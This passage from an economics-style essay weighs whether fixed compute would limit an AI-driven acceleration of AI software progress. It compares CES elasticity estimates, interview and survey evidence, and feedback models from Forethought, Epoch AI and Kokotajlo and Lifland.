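This doesn't explain all measured progress. Cunningham and colleagues base their 700-fold estimate on a fixed level of performance. Larger training runs can't produce that kind of gain, so researchers must have found many improvements that work at what is now a small scale. They may still have needed large experiments to find them.

Scale-dependent gains are also hard to discover with small experiments. For example, a new method's efficiency relative to the existing one might double with every tenfold increase in compute, with the two breaking even at 10^23 calculations. In a test at 10^21 calculations, the new method would need four times as much compute as the existing one, and most researchers would drop it. At 10^26, it would need only an eighth as much. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may exist, and that limits on compute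 would therefore make improvements harder both to find and to benefit from.

The mistake about model size and data is a real example. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, their recipe and the later one perform about equally well, and they differ only in larger models. But later studies attribute the mistake partly to the small models and partly to errors of method. Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of their count and used the same warm-up period for every training run. More careful researchers might have avoided those errors without any more compute, so the episode partly supports both sides.

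These results also don't establish the claim about a fixed stock of chips. A laboratory that stopped buying chips could still test ideas at the scale of its current largest models, though it couldn't run more of these tests each year or make them larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute at which innovations yield gains, not the compute that people needed to discover them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore cite the paper as evidence that training compute could be a bottleneck, and list experimental compute separately.

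The experiments also suggest a way around the problem, since a series of small experiments can reveal a trend that a single one would miss. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage by comparing results across several model sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters. However, they knew in advance which architecture had won, which made their test much easier than picking one promising idea out of thousands.

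Researchers who expected larger compute budgets every year had good reason to look for methods that work well at scale. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for other kinds of improvement. The study also ends in 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, and includes no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI later suggested might be responsible for most software progress.

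### Which premises the view needs

Forethought agrees with the sceptics that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether experiments are hard to replace, whether better software reduces the compute that useful experiments need, and how much waste there is to remove. If efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more useful experiments on the same chips, then experiments are not the fixed input that the sceptics assume. And if AI researchers could make each experiment a thousand times as informative, the slowdown might come too late to matter much.

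Not every sceptic relies on all these premises. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Smith's summary, Naam argues that because of diminishing returns, faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't supply that compute. In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that diminishing returns remain even when autonomous AI systems do all the research. His figure of 5–10 describes the whole loop, so it is not an estimate of how much compute limits research. His argument about diminishing returns also doesn't depend on research having a maximum speed.

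Erdil and Barnett's manufacturing example implies a maximum of about six times today's pace if labour and compute have equal weights. Forethought finds a maximum that low implausible, but suggests that sceptics could accept and defend it. Ho and Whitfill's Cobb–Douglas calculation avoids the problem because it has no upper limit. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold and a millionfold increase raises it a hundredfold, yet progress still slows at all their central estimates of r. Evidence that abundant labour could speed up research twentyfold would therefore count heavily against the manufacturing elasticity, but it wouldn't refute the Cobb–Douglas version of the objection.

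## The view that AI researchers can work around fixed compute

A lab with a fixed stock of chips could still do research much faster if abundant AI labour let it learn much more from each unit of compute. Tom Davidson makes the fullest case for this in Forethought's report on compute bottlenecks, a rough research note published in April 2025 and updated in May. He accepts that compute limits research, but thinks AI researchers could make progress many times faster before they reach the limit.

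Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reach a bolder conclusion in *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Their median estimate is that artificial superintelligence arrives about a year after AI systems overtake the best human coders, without any increase in training compute.

### Learning more from each experiment

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra chips. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but they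 disagreed about how much the copies could relieve it.

Researchers can save compute by comparing methods in a series of small experiments and extrapolating, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the LSTM and the Transformer. If the largest of five runs uses 1% of the compute of a full-scale test, and each smaller run uses half as much as the one above it, the whole series uses less than 2%. The interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so abundant labour would make many more of them possible. But one researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, so researchers could have missed its benefit in small tests.

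AI researchers could also stop failed experiments early. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with no one watching. If nine in ten experiments fail, and a researcher watching constantly could recognise each failure a fifth of the way through, ten experiments would use as much compute as 2.8 complete ones. The laboratory could then run about 3.6 times as many. Even if failures were recognised instantly, it could run at most ten times as many, because the successful experiment still has to finish.

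AI researchers could save compute by designing experiments better before running them. They could check the code for bugs, rule out confounding factors and test several changes in one run. One interviewee expected a large gain from avoiding bugs, among which they counted experiments on misguided questions. Another thought that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

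The table gives the interviewees' estimates as multiples of today's speed. The first three columns of estimates apply to the experimental part of a project, and the last column applies to AI progress as a whole.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.5–3 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | 3.3 |
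| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.10–1.15 | 1.15–1.20 | 3–10 |

All five researchers were describing the same scenario, but if the three savings multiply, experiments finish about 1.6 times as fast by the first researcher's figures and at least 40 times as fast by the third's.

Abundant labour could also improve the software on which experiments run. The second researcher expected four changes to double training speed each: storing some numbers with fewer digits, adjusting the model's architecture, choosing training data better and improving the optimiser, the algorithm that updates a network during training. Together they would make training 16 times as fast. However, one interviewee who listed the same improvements pointed out that laboratories would still need compute to test them.

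Kokotajlo and Lifland add a gain from moving compute between teams. Today, a team given all of a company's chips instead of a fifth of them might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people write code. If AI systems wrote the code almost instantly, the team could work about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland combine this gain with those from smaller, less wasteful and more elaborate experiments, and subtract something for the blind spots that identical AI systems share. They estimate that superhuman coders would speed up software progress 5.8-fold (90% interval 3.4 to 10), which they round to five.

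### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Most of these savings eventually run out, as the sceptics argue. Davidson replies that research needs experiments, and that compute matters only because it lets researchers run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same compute. Forethought made the same point in an earlier report on a software explosion, noting that better algorithms have long reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need.

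The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, A. If the number of useful experiments does too, doubling A doubles both inputs to research. Research effort then doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution, even if the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so a long-run explosion requires only that r be above 1.

The result depends on how much efficiency gains reduce the compute that useful experiments need. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run only 1.4 times as many useful experiments. If the inputs are complements, research effort eventually grows with the square root of A, and r has to exceed 2. If useful experiments still need as much compute as before, as sceptics believe of near-frontier experiments, the original result returns and no r is high enough. So this argument, if it works, supports the optimistic view more than any likely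 revision of σ would.

### Smarter and faster researchers

Estimates of σ from other industries reflect what happens when a firm has more workers relative to its capital. Forethought objects that AI systems would also become smarter and think faster. Davidson expects compute to limit those gains less than it limits the gain from extra workers, so he raises his estimate of ρ.

Better researchers can learn more from each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the skill of choosing informative experiments and drawing correct conclusions from them "research taste". If better taste doubles what a laboratory learns from each experiment, it has the same effect in the production function as doubling research compute, so the ceiling on research effort doubles. Extra researchers with the same taste only bring the laboratory closer to the existing ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland also use this argument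 to answer the objection that the slowest step must set the pace of research. A laboratory that chose experiments twice as valuable would progress twice as fast even if each one took as long as before.

Thirty copies of a researcher may duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast would do neither, but would have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of normal (the formula they give yields 26%), so thinking 30 times as fast would speed up research about sevenfold. Having 30 times as many researchers as well would only triple that pace.

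There is little evidence for their figure of 22%. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their work to 60% of its usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at leading companies, then used a power law to extend that guess to a thirtyfold cut. Using a power law amounts to assuming Cobb–Douglas, here with a weight of about 0.4 on compute, which rules out any ceiling on progress with fixed compute.

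Cobb–Douglas fits the poll itself badly. Under Cobb–Douglas, anyone who slows to 60% of their normal speed after a tenfold cut in compute should work 67% faster with ten times the compute, but the median answer was 18%. A CES function that matches both medians has a ρ of about −0.6, lower than the manufacturing estimate. Its ceiling is still almost 40, because it gives compute a weight of only 0.12. Six informal answers from people whose work needs little compute aren't conclusive, but they don't support the claim that compute bottlenecks are weak.

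### The survey of eight researchers

Davidson's main evidence that ability matters is a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland conducted between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than as good as the median. The median of the eight answers was a factor of 6.25, or 3.25 for research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of four before seeing the answers.

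Kokotajlo and Lifland only paraphrase the question and don't publish the individual answers or their range. If the eight respondents were a random sample, the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer would have about a 93% chance of containing the true median, but readers can't tell whether that interval runs from five to eight or from two to fifty. The respondents were also not a random sample, since they were friends of two people who expect rapid progress.

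Wording can affect such answers too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the April forecast, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose forecasts varied greatly depending on how the question was asked. The question in the survey of eight, as paraphrased, doesn't mention compute, although Kokotajlo and Lifland later describe the result as assuming a fixed compute budget. A respondent who assumed that better researchers would get more chips would have given a higher number.

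Even at face value, the survey result is compatible with strong bottlenecks. A real company already employs some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland take the square root and assume that giving everyone top ability would make today's research 2.5 times as fast. With equal weights, the manufacturing elasticity allows more than that, up to 5.7 times today's pace. The survey conflicts with that elasticity only if AI systems far above the human range bring similar gains again.

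Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the gains from better researchers continue at the same rate beyond the human range. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, measured in doublings. They therefore multiply the pace by 3.25 twice, which raises their estimate from 25 times the unaided human pace to about 250. They argue that returns to research taste show no sign of flattening among the best people, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the end of the human range. That is a good reason to expect some further gain, but weak evidence that the next two steps are each as large as the one that eight friends estimated.

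Proponents of this view also cite the very high pay of top researchers. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* describes the idea that these researchers are simply far better than others as the "naive explanation". Small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay when researchers control an expensive resource. Someone who directs $1 billion of compute and wastes 1% less of it than a colleague saves $10 million.

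### One route may be enough

A CES function with σ below 1 describes a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Davidson suggests thinking about the strongest link instead. AI researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, use AI systems to generate training data, or build better scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools, divide up tasks and check its own work). The compute objection succeeds only if every route needs more compute, because a laboratory could move its effort to whichever route needed the least. Davidson connects this with the finding that substitution is usually easier in the long run, once producers have had time to change their methods.

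For example, suppose one route supplies 95% of today's progress and has the manufacturing elasticity, while another supplies 5% and follows Cobb–Douglas, and both give labour and compute equal weight. If labour on each route rises a thousandfold, total progress is about six times as fast as today, and most of it still comes from the first route. If labour rises a millionfold, progress is about 55 times as fast, and the second route supplies 90% of it.

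The interviews include some possible examples of the second route. One researcher said that a lack of talent limits fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, more than a lack of compute does. Another imagined organising AI systems into a bureaucracy that produced better work than any single model, then training the next model on its output. Repeating this would create a feedback loop.

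Both routes need compute. Generating data takes inference compute, and a laboratory has to train a model on the data to find out whether it helps. Testing scaffolding takes less compute, but scaffolding can improve a weak model only so much. The calculation above also adds the two routes together, which assumes that progress on one can replace progress on the other. If better scaffolding helps only models with better architectures and training methods, the routes are complements, and the slow one limits the fast one. Davidson's argument therefore needs a route that takes little compute and can produce a lot of progress by itself, and no one has yet identified one that clearly does both.

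### The argument from maximum speed

Davidson bases his preferred range for ρ on his view of the maximum speed. In the Forethought report, he calls a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times "kinda implausible". With equal weights in the ceiling formula, those speeds correspond to ρ values of about −0.3 and −0.2. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, so almost all of them imply a maximum that he finds too low. He therefore considers −0.2 to 0 the most likely range.

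No one has observed this maximum, or anything close to it. Davidson bases his view on thinking through what abundant labour could do and on conversations with AI researchers. He points out that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and would gain much less from optimising every step. That is a fair reason to expect AI research to differ from manufacturing, but it doesn't establish how large the maximum is. His figure comes from intuition, and ρ expresses the same intuition in different units, so citing ρ as evidence that compute is a weak constraint would be circular.

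The conversion also depends on assumptions about compute's weight and about duplicated work:

| Assumptions | ρ if the maximum speed is 10 | ρ if the maximum speed is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, λ = 1 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Compute's weight 0.3, λ = 1 | −0.52 | −0.35 |
| Compute's weight two-thirds, λ = 1 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Equal weights, λ = 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

Someone who shares Davidson's intuition about a maximum of 30 could therefore accept a ρ close to the manufacturing estimate of −0.4, provided compute has a low weight.

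The five interviews give a rough check, because they concern a large but finite increase in labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the geometric mean of the answers at about five times today's overall pace of AI progress. With 900 times the labour and equal weights, research effort rises 4.8-fold if ρ is −0.4, tenfold if it is −0.2 and thirtyfold under Cobb–Douglas. The average answer therefore matches the manufacturing elasticity, a ρ of −0.4, almost exactly. But about half of AI progress comes from growing training compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland double the answer to estimate the effect on software. That gives tenfold, which matches −0.2. The choice between Epoch AI's number and the bottom of Davidson's range thus depends on one rough adjustment to five people's guesses. The individual answers, once doubled, range from 3, which implies a ρ of about −0.6, to 40, which is more than Cobb–Douglas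 allows.

Estimating the savings one at a time, as Davidson did, seems to produce higher figures than asking for the total directly. The interviewees' separate speed-ups multiply to about 14 on average, almost three times their direct estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland had a similar result when they considered AI systems that match the best human researchers but are 30 times as fast and as numerous. Their separate gains multiplied to 417, which they thought too high, and they settled on 25 after turning to surveys. The savings probably overlap, since stopping an experiment early saves less compute if researchers have already shrunk it.

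Davidson suggests that sceptics could accept a low maximum, and some interviewees' answers support that position. The first and fifth researchers expected savings of only 5–30% from each of the three changes to experiments, even with 900 times the labour, and one interviewee said that companies already use their chips very efficiently. A sceptic could add that even unlimited intelligence doesn't reduce the noise in a result. The position's weakness is that it holds only if human researchers are already near the limit. Despite predicting those small savings, the fifth researcher expected ten years of progress to take only one or two.

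Davidson also offers a thought experiment against any ceiling, tentatively crediting it to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An infinite number of AI researchers could replace experimental compute entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson calls this a toy example that would be infeasible in practice. AI researchers also run on chips, and would use far more compute to do the arithmetic than the experiment needs.

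### The forecast and later revisions

Davidson's conclusion is more cautious than his arguments might suggest. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, AI progress will increase effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware, and he calls these numbers very tentative. He expects the bottlenecks to matter little while total cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution and a lot once it is 100,000 times or more, though he says they could take effect much sooner or much later. He was also unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch AI, which has since called the evidence for a compute bottleneck "shaky" and accepted that automated researchers might plausibly overcome it.

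Davidson thought a smaller burst was more likely. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he estimated a 50% chance that three years of normal AI progress would happen in one year once AI systems had fully automated AI research, in work that was still forthcoming in April 2025. He equated that much progress with three or four orders of magnitude.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning to their forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and published the new model that replaced it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI assistance now doubles the speed of coding. That figure helps estimate when automated coders will arrive, but it doesn't measure how much research a laboratory could do once it had more coders than its chips could support.

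Davidson's May 2025 update kept the 10–40% range, and he does not appear to have published a revised figure since.

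## The view that one constant elasticity cannot carry the forecast

Erdil and Barnett's manufacturing figure and Davidson's preferred range for ρ are both based on the assumption that one elasticity describes research at every mix of labour and compute. Some critics reject that assumption, regardless of what they expect to happen once AI systems do the research.

Forethought shares part of this worry. Economists often estimate ρ from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a forecast of automated research assumes the curve holds across several orders of magnitude. Forethought's report calls this extrapolation "truly heroic" and adds that there is little evidence for the exact shape of the CES curve. Within a twofold range, the curves for different elasticities are almost the same, so data from that range can't show what a thousandfold increase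 would do.

### Running the curve backwards

A CES curve that holds for the future should also give sensible results for 2012, because AI research has already been through changes as large as those the forecast covers. A comment posted under Forethought's report estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. Labour in frontier research grew by three or perhaps four orders of magnitude, but only by about two after adjusting for quality and limits on working in parallel.

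Suppose labour and compute have equal shares of marginal research output today, and that since 2012 compute has grown by a factor of 10^8 and labour by 10^3. Labour per unit of compute was therefore 100,000 times higher in 2012 than it is today. A 100,000-fold increase in AI researchers on today's chips would change the ratio by the same amount.

| ρ | Labour's share of marginal output in 2012 | Gain in research effort if labour had doubled in 2012 | Research effort with unlimited labour in 2012, as a multiple of the actual level |
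|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1% | 0.6% | 1.025 |
| −0.2 | 9% | 6% | 1.6 |
| −0.1 | 24% | 18% | 16 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 50% | 41% | No limit |

At the manufacturing elasticity, twice as many researchers would have made almost no difference in 2012, and even an unlimited number would have sped up research by only 2.5%. The commenter doubts this. Nobody ran the experiment, so the objection relies on judgement about what more researchers could have done with the computers of the time. Many people would share that judgement, and it counts heavily against ρ = −0.4, less against −0.2 and hardly at all against −0.1.

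The forecast also depends on the year on which the curve is centred. The commenter thinks extra labour would clearly have been valuable three or four years earlier, when laboratories had about a hundredth of the compute. Suppose the shares were equal then, with ρ = −0.4. If compute has since grown a hundredfold and labour hasn't grown at all, labour is now the scarce input, and unlimited labour could make research 144 times as fast. If labour has grown tenfold, unlimited labour could make research 23 times as fast. Centring the same curve on today gives a maximum of 5.7 times the current speed. A low elasticity therefore implies a low maximum speed only if compute is already fairly scarce relative to labour.

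CES treats its two inputs symmetrically, so it also limits how much extra compute can speed up the research of a fixed staff. Suppose a laboratory has today's researchers, but its only computer is a person with an abacus who completes one calculation every ten seconds. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, CES implies that replacing the abacus with a chip that does 10^15 calculations per second would make research only 5.7 times as fast, which is absurd.

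The absurdity comes from the equal weights, however, so the abacus example does not refute CES. In the abacus laboratory, another researcher would be nearly worthless because they would have nothing to compute with. If the true curve has ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at today's inputs, then replacing today's compute with an abacus, while keeping the same staff, raises compute's weight to about 99.99996%. With that weight, the chip makes research almost two quadrillion times as fast. The weight γ depends on the mix of inputs that the modeller sets equal to 1, so it has to change with the starting point even though the curve stays the same.

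A constant elasticity is harder to reconcile with the history. At ρ = −0.4, compute's share of marginal output would have fallen from 99% in 2012 to 50% today, and another 13 years of the same trends would bring it down to 1%. The commenter calls it "an astonishing coincidence" that the two inputs should be in balance now. That seems too strong. On these trends, both shares would stay between 10% and 90% for about 12 years, so being in that period now isn't very surprising.

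Spending is a more serious problem. If laboratories minimise their costs, compute's share of research spending should have fallen along with its share of output, and the commenter thinks it clearly has not. Cheaper chips would explain why laboratories now use more compute per researcher, but with an elasticity of 0.71, a 100,000-fold increase in that ratio would require compute's relative price to fall ten-million-fold. Calculations per dollar would have had to double about every seven months, compared with roughly two years for Moore's law.

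### Changing what counts as an input

One way to defend a low elasticity is to let the productivity of each input change over time. Better tools make researchers more productive, so effective labour may have grown faster than the number of researchers. But keeping the shares constant would require each researcher to have become 100,000 times as productive since 2012.

A more plausible repair replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. If such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a laboratory can run

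E = 100 · K_res / K_train

of them, where K_res is its research compute and K_train is the compute used in its largest run. When both grow a hundredfold, E stays the same. If E has been roughly constant for a decade while effective labour has grown tenfold, ρ = −0.4 implies that labour's share has fallen from 50% to 28%. Compute would have become more of a constraint, but extra researchers would still be useful. This version also explains the spending, because laboratories need ever more compute just to run the same number of experiments.

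Forethought argues that the repair implies a slowdown in software progress that didn't happen. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen considerably over ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. But the relevant number may be how many each leading company can run, which could have stayed constant while the world total fell. A company that spends half as much on experiments as on its model can run 500 experiments at 0.1% of full scale, whether the model costs $1 million or $100 million.

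Another thought experiment challenges both versions. It compares OpenAI with a company that has the same chips but whose employees think a hundred times more slowly. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, that company's research would be about 26 times slower than OpenAI's, yet employees who thought a hundred times faster than OpenAI's would make research only 3.9 times as fast. It is unclear why the returns to faster thinking should drop so sharply at the level of OpenAI's current staff. A defender of CES can answer that companies choose how many chips to buy with their staff in mind. If the inputs are strong complements, a cost-minimising company won't buy chips that its researchers can't use, so it will stay near the point where those returns drop.

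A low maximum speed doesn't require CES at all. Extra compute might always help, for instance, while labour multiplies the result by an amount that levels off:

F = K^0.5 · 10L / (9 + L)

With both inputs at 1 today, research effort is 1, and unlimited labour raises it to 10. In 2012, with a thousandth of today's labour, doubling the number of researchers would have almost doubled research effort. This function therefore gives a sensible result for 2012 and still limits research to ten times today's pace. It also has the odd implication that extra labour would eventually become worthless even if compute grew just as fast. That might happen if no further thought could improve the design of an experiment and small experiments no longer helped researchers predict how very large models behave. The historical objection is therefore good evidence against a low-σ CES curve in raw compute, but much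 weaker evidence against a ceiling.

### Software that improves both inputs

A CES function describes how the inputs available at one time combine into research at that time. The maximum speed of research is a static figure of this kind, because it leaves software as it is today. A forecast also has to include what accumulated discoveries do for the same chips and researchers later on. One alternative extends Jones's model by giving software a separate effect on each input:

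dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (A^a · K)^u · (A^b · L)^v

The exponents u and v are the returns to compute and to labour. The new parameters are a, which measures how much better software increases the useful work done by a given amount of experimental compute, and b, which does the same for researchers. Because b covers both the number of AI researchers that the chips can run and their ability, it can be greater than 1. If the chips are fixed, K and L are constants, and the power of A on the right-hand side is

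m = φ + a·u + b·v

An explosion requires m to be above 1. For example, suppose φ is 0 and u and v are both one half. Then a and b must add up to more than 2. If each doubling of software efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, b only has to exceed 1. If efficiency gains don't reduce that compute at all, b has to exceed 2, so each doubling of efficiency would have to more than quadruple the work that AI researchers do.

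This model allows an explosion on fixed chips if better software improves researchers enough, even if it never reduces the compute that experiments need. A CES function with σ below 1 rules that out for any φ below 1. This model also sets no limit on what a sudden influx of labour can achieve. If its exponents stay constant, an acceleration never ends, but the exponents would presumably fall as software approached the physical limits of the chips.

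But the new model still has an elasticity. It multiplies powers of K and L, which gives a Cobb–Douglas function, so it assumes that σ is 1. CES is also compatible with Jones's equation, since Whitfill and Wu put one inside the other. The new model contributes the parameters a and b, which can be added to a CES function just as easily.

The optimists' argument about cheaper experiments is a simple case of this, in which one measure of efficiency, A, multiplies experiments and researchers equally. In practice, the two could improve at different rates. Most experimental compute probably goes to training models, while AI researchers run on inference. Let X be the efficiency of experiments and Y the efficiency of AI researchers:

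dX/dt = X^φ_X · F^λ

dY/dt = Y^φ_Y · F^λ

Research effort F now depends on X · K_res and Y · K_inf, where K_inf is inference compute and both K_res and K_inf are fixed. Each kind of efficiency has its own returns to research, r_X = λ/(1 − φ_X) and r_Y = λ/(1 − φ_Y), where φ_X and φ_Y are both below 1.

In steady growth, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort. If effort grows by 1%, then, X grows by r_X% and Y by r_Y%. These gains feed back into effort in proportion to each input's share of marginal output. With s again standing for labour's share, the feedback is strong enough for acceleration if

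s · r_Y + (1 − s) · r_X > 1

If experiments never come to need less compute, r_X is 0 and the condition becomes s > 1/r, the test for fixed experimental compute. Otherwise, the elasticity determines what the weighted average approaches. If the inputs are complements, the slower-growing one becomes the bottleneck and its share approaches 1, so the smaller of the two returns has to exceed 1. With Cobb–Douglas, the shares stay constant. If the inputs are substitutes, the share of the faster-growing one approaches 1, so only the larger return has to exceed 1.

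Complementarity therefore does not affect the long-run outcome when both returns are on the same side of 1. With r_X = 1.2 and r_Y = 2, progress explodes even if research needs its inputs in fixed proportions. If both returns are below 1, progress slows down even when the inputs are perfect substitutes. The elasticity determines the outcome only when the returns are on opposite sides of 1. With r_X = 0.8 and r_Y = 2, progress accelerates under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, because the average return is 1.4, but it eventually slows down if the inputs are complements. With these returns, a thousandfold gain in the efficiency of AI researchers would come with only about a 16-fold gain in the efficiency of experiments.

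No one has measured r_X and r_Y separately. Most published estimates of r for AI concern training efficiency, so they are better guides to r_X than to r_Y. The central estimates for computer vision and language models are above 1, but most of their ranges extend well below 1.

The near-frontier version of CES is also a problem for this argument. When algorithms improve, a laboratory can train a given model with less compute, but it usually spends the savings on a more capable model. If useful experiments have to keep pace with that model, the efficiency gain cancels out of the ratio E, and r_X is effectively 0. A laboratory could avoid this by delaying more capable models. It would keep improving the algorithms for training models at today's capability, run more experiments as each one needed less compute, and later use its much larger AI workforce and better algorithms to build more capable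 models.

That plan depends on the improvements being useful on a fixed stock of chips. Scale-dependent innovations, as Epoch AI points out, create a compute bottleneck of their own. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability, C, depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, T, as follows:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does not increase capability until the laboratory gets more training compute. Beyond that limit, better algorithms would no longer produce better AI researchers, and the loop would stop whatever the elasticity between labour and experiments.

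### Measuring the feedback at one point

Instead of choosing a production function, Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is at a given moment. They break it into steps and measure each as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. With r again standing for the returns to software research, progress is accelerating if

r · ε_RC · ε_CA > 1

Here ε_CA is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and ε_RC is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. Suppose r is 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.4%. The product of the three is 0.8, so progress slows. A different scale for capability might change the 2% to 4%, but it would also change the 0.4% to 0.2%. The product would still be 0.8, so the test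 doesn't depend on a correct scale for intelligence.

It also works for any smooth production function, because it uses only the slope at the current mix of inputs. In the simpler model where AI systems supply all the labour and better software only lets more of them run, the product of ε_RC and ε_CA is labour's share, s, and the test is again s > 1/r. A laboratory that could measure the product directly could tell whether progress was accelerating without knowing σ. Based on a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is still too weak.

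How long an acceleration lasts depends on how fast ε_RC falls once experimental compute becomes a bottleneck. As they note, the substitutability of labour and compute controls this speed. With CES, each doubling of labour relative to compute multiplies the ratio of labour's share to compute's share, s/(1 − s), by the same factor, 2^ρ. The ratio halves if ρ is −1, falls by 24% if ρ is −0.4 and by 13% if ρ is −0.2.

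The same measurements of s and r can be consistent with either a brief acceleration or a permanent one. Suppose a laboratory finds that labour's share, s, is 0.6 and r is 2. The share is above the one half required for acceleration, so progress is accelerating. With experimental compute fixed, the acceleration ends after labour has grown 2.8-fold if ρ is −0.4, 7.6-fold if it is −0.2 and 58-fold if it is −0.1. Under Cobb–Douglas it doesn't end.

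The strength of the feedback can also change for reasons unrelated to this elasticity. It rises as AI systems take over more of the research, and it falls if they can improve only some of the algorithms that matter. Cunningham and colleagues expect the second effect to produce "growth spurts". In their example, training a model requires two processes, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If the two use the same amount of compute at first, making one a hundred times as efficient cuts the total compute by just under half. A laboratory might see rapid acceleration on the easier process and then a stall, even if its AI researchers needed no experimental compute. Some processes also have a low natural limit on improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

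### The case for keeping CES

CES is the simplest production function that includes complements, Cobb–Douglas and substitutes. Its rivals allow more possibilities by adding quantities that nobody has measured, such as separate returns for experiments and researchers, or a limit on labour that doesn't depend on compute. With these extra free parameters, a modeller could fit the historical record and still forecast almost anything. The feedback test avoids most of these choices, but Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence about ε_RC, and one measurement of it couldn't show what happens after a thousandfold increase in labour. Any longer forecast needs a rule for how the feedback changes, and a constant σ is the simplest one.

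## Whether estimates from other industries apply to AI research

A modeller who assumes a constant elasticity has to choose its value. Studies of labour and capital in other industries have far better data than anyone has on AI research, but applying their estimates means treating chips as machinery and research as production.

### The manufacturing estimate

Epoch AI took its elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014), a working paper that estimated the elasticity for US manufacturing at about 0.7 and described it as stable since 1970. In the published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021) report a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline, so Epoch AI's number is at the top of their range.

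Economists can't estimate σ from a record of inputs and outputs over time alone, because technology may change at the same time as the mix of inputs. They also need variation in the price of one input that is unrelated to technology. Oberfield and Raval used differences in wages between local labour markets, assuming that machines cost about the same everywhere. Their data come from a five-yearly US government census of more than 180,000 plants. Between 1987 and 2007, plants in areas with 10% higher wages typically used 3–5% more capital per unit of labour, which implies an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant.

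High wages might reflect unusually skilled workers or productive plants. Oberfield and Raval therefore adjusted wages for education and experience, and also tried using only wage differences with outside causes, such as a pleasant climate that makes people willing to work for less. Those estimates ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

A whole industry can substitute more easily than a plant. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on labour have to raise their prices more, and customers switch to plants that use more machinery. In the simplest version of the model,

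σ_total = (1 − χ) · σ_plant + χ · ε

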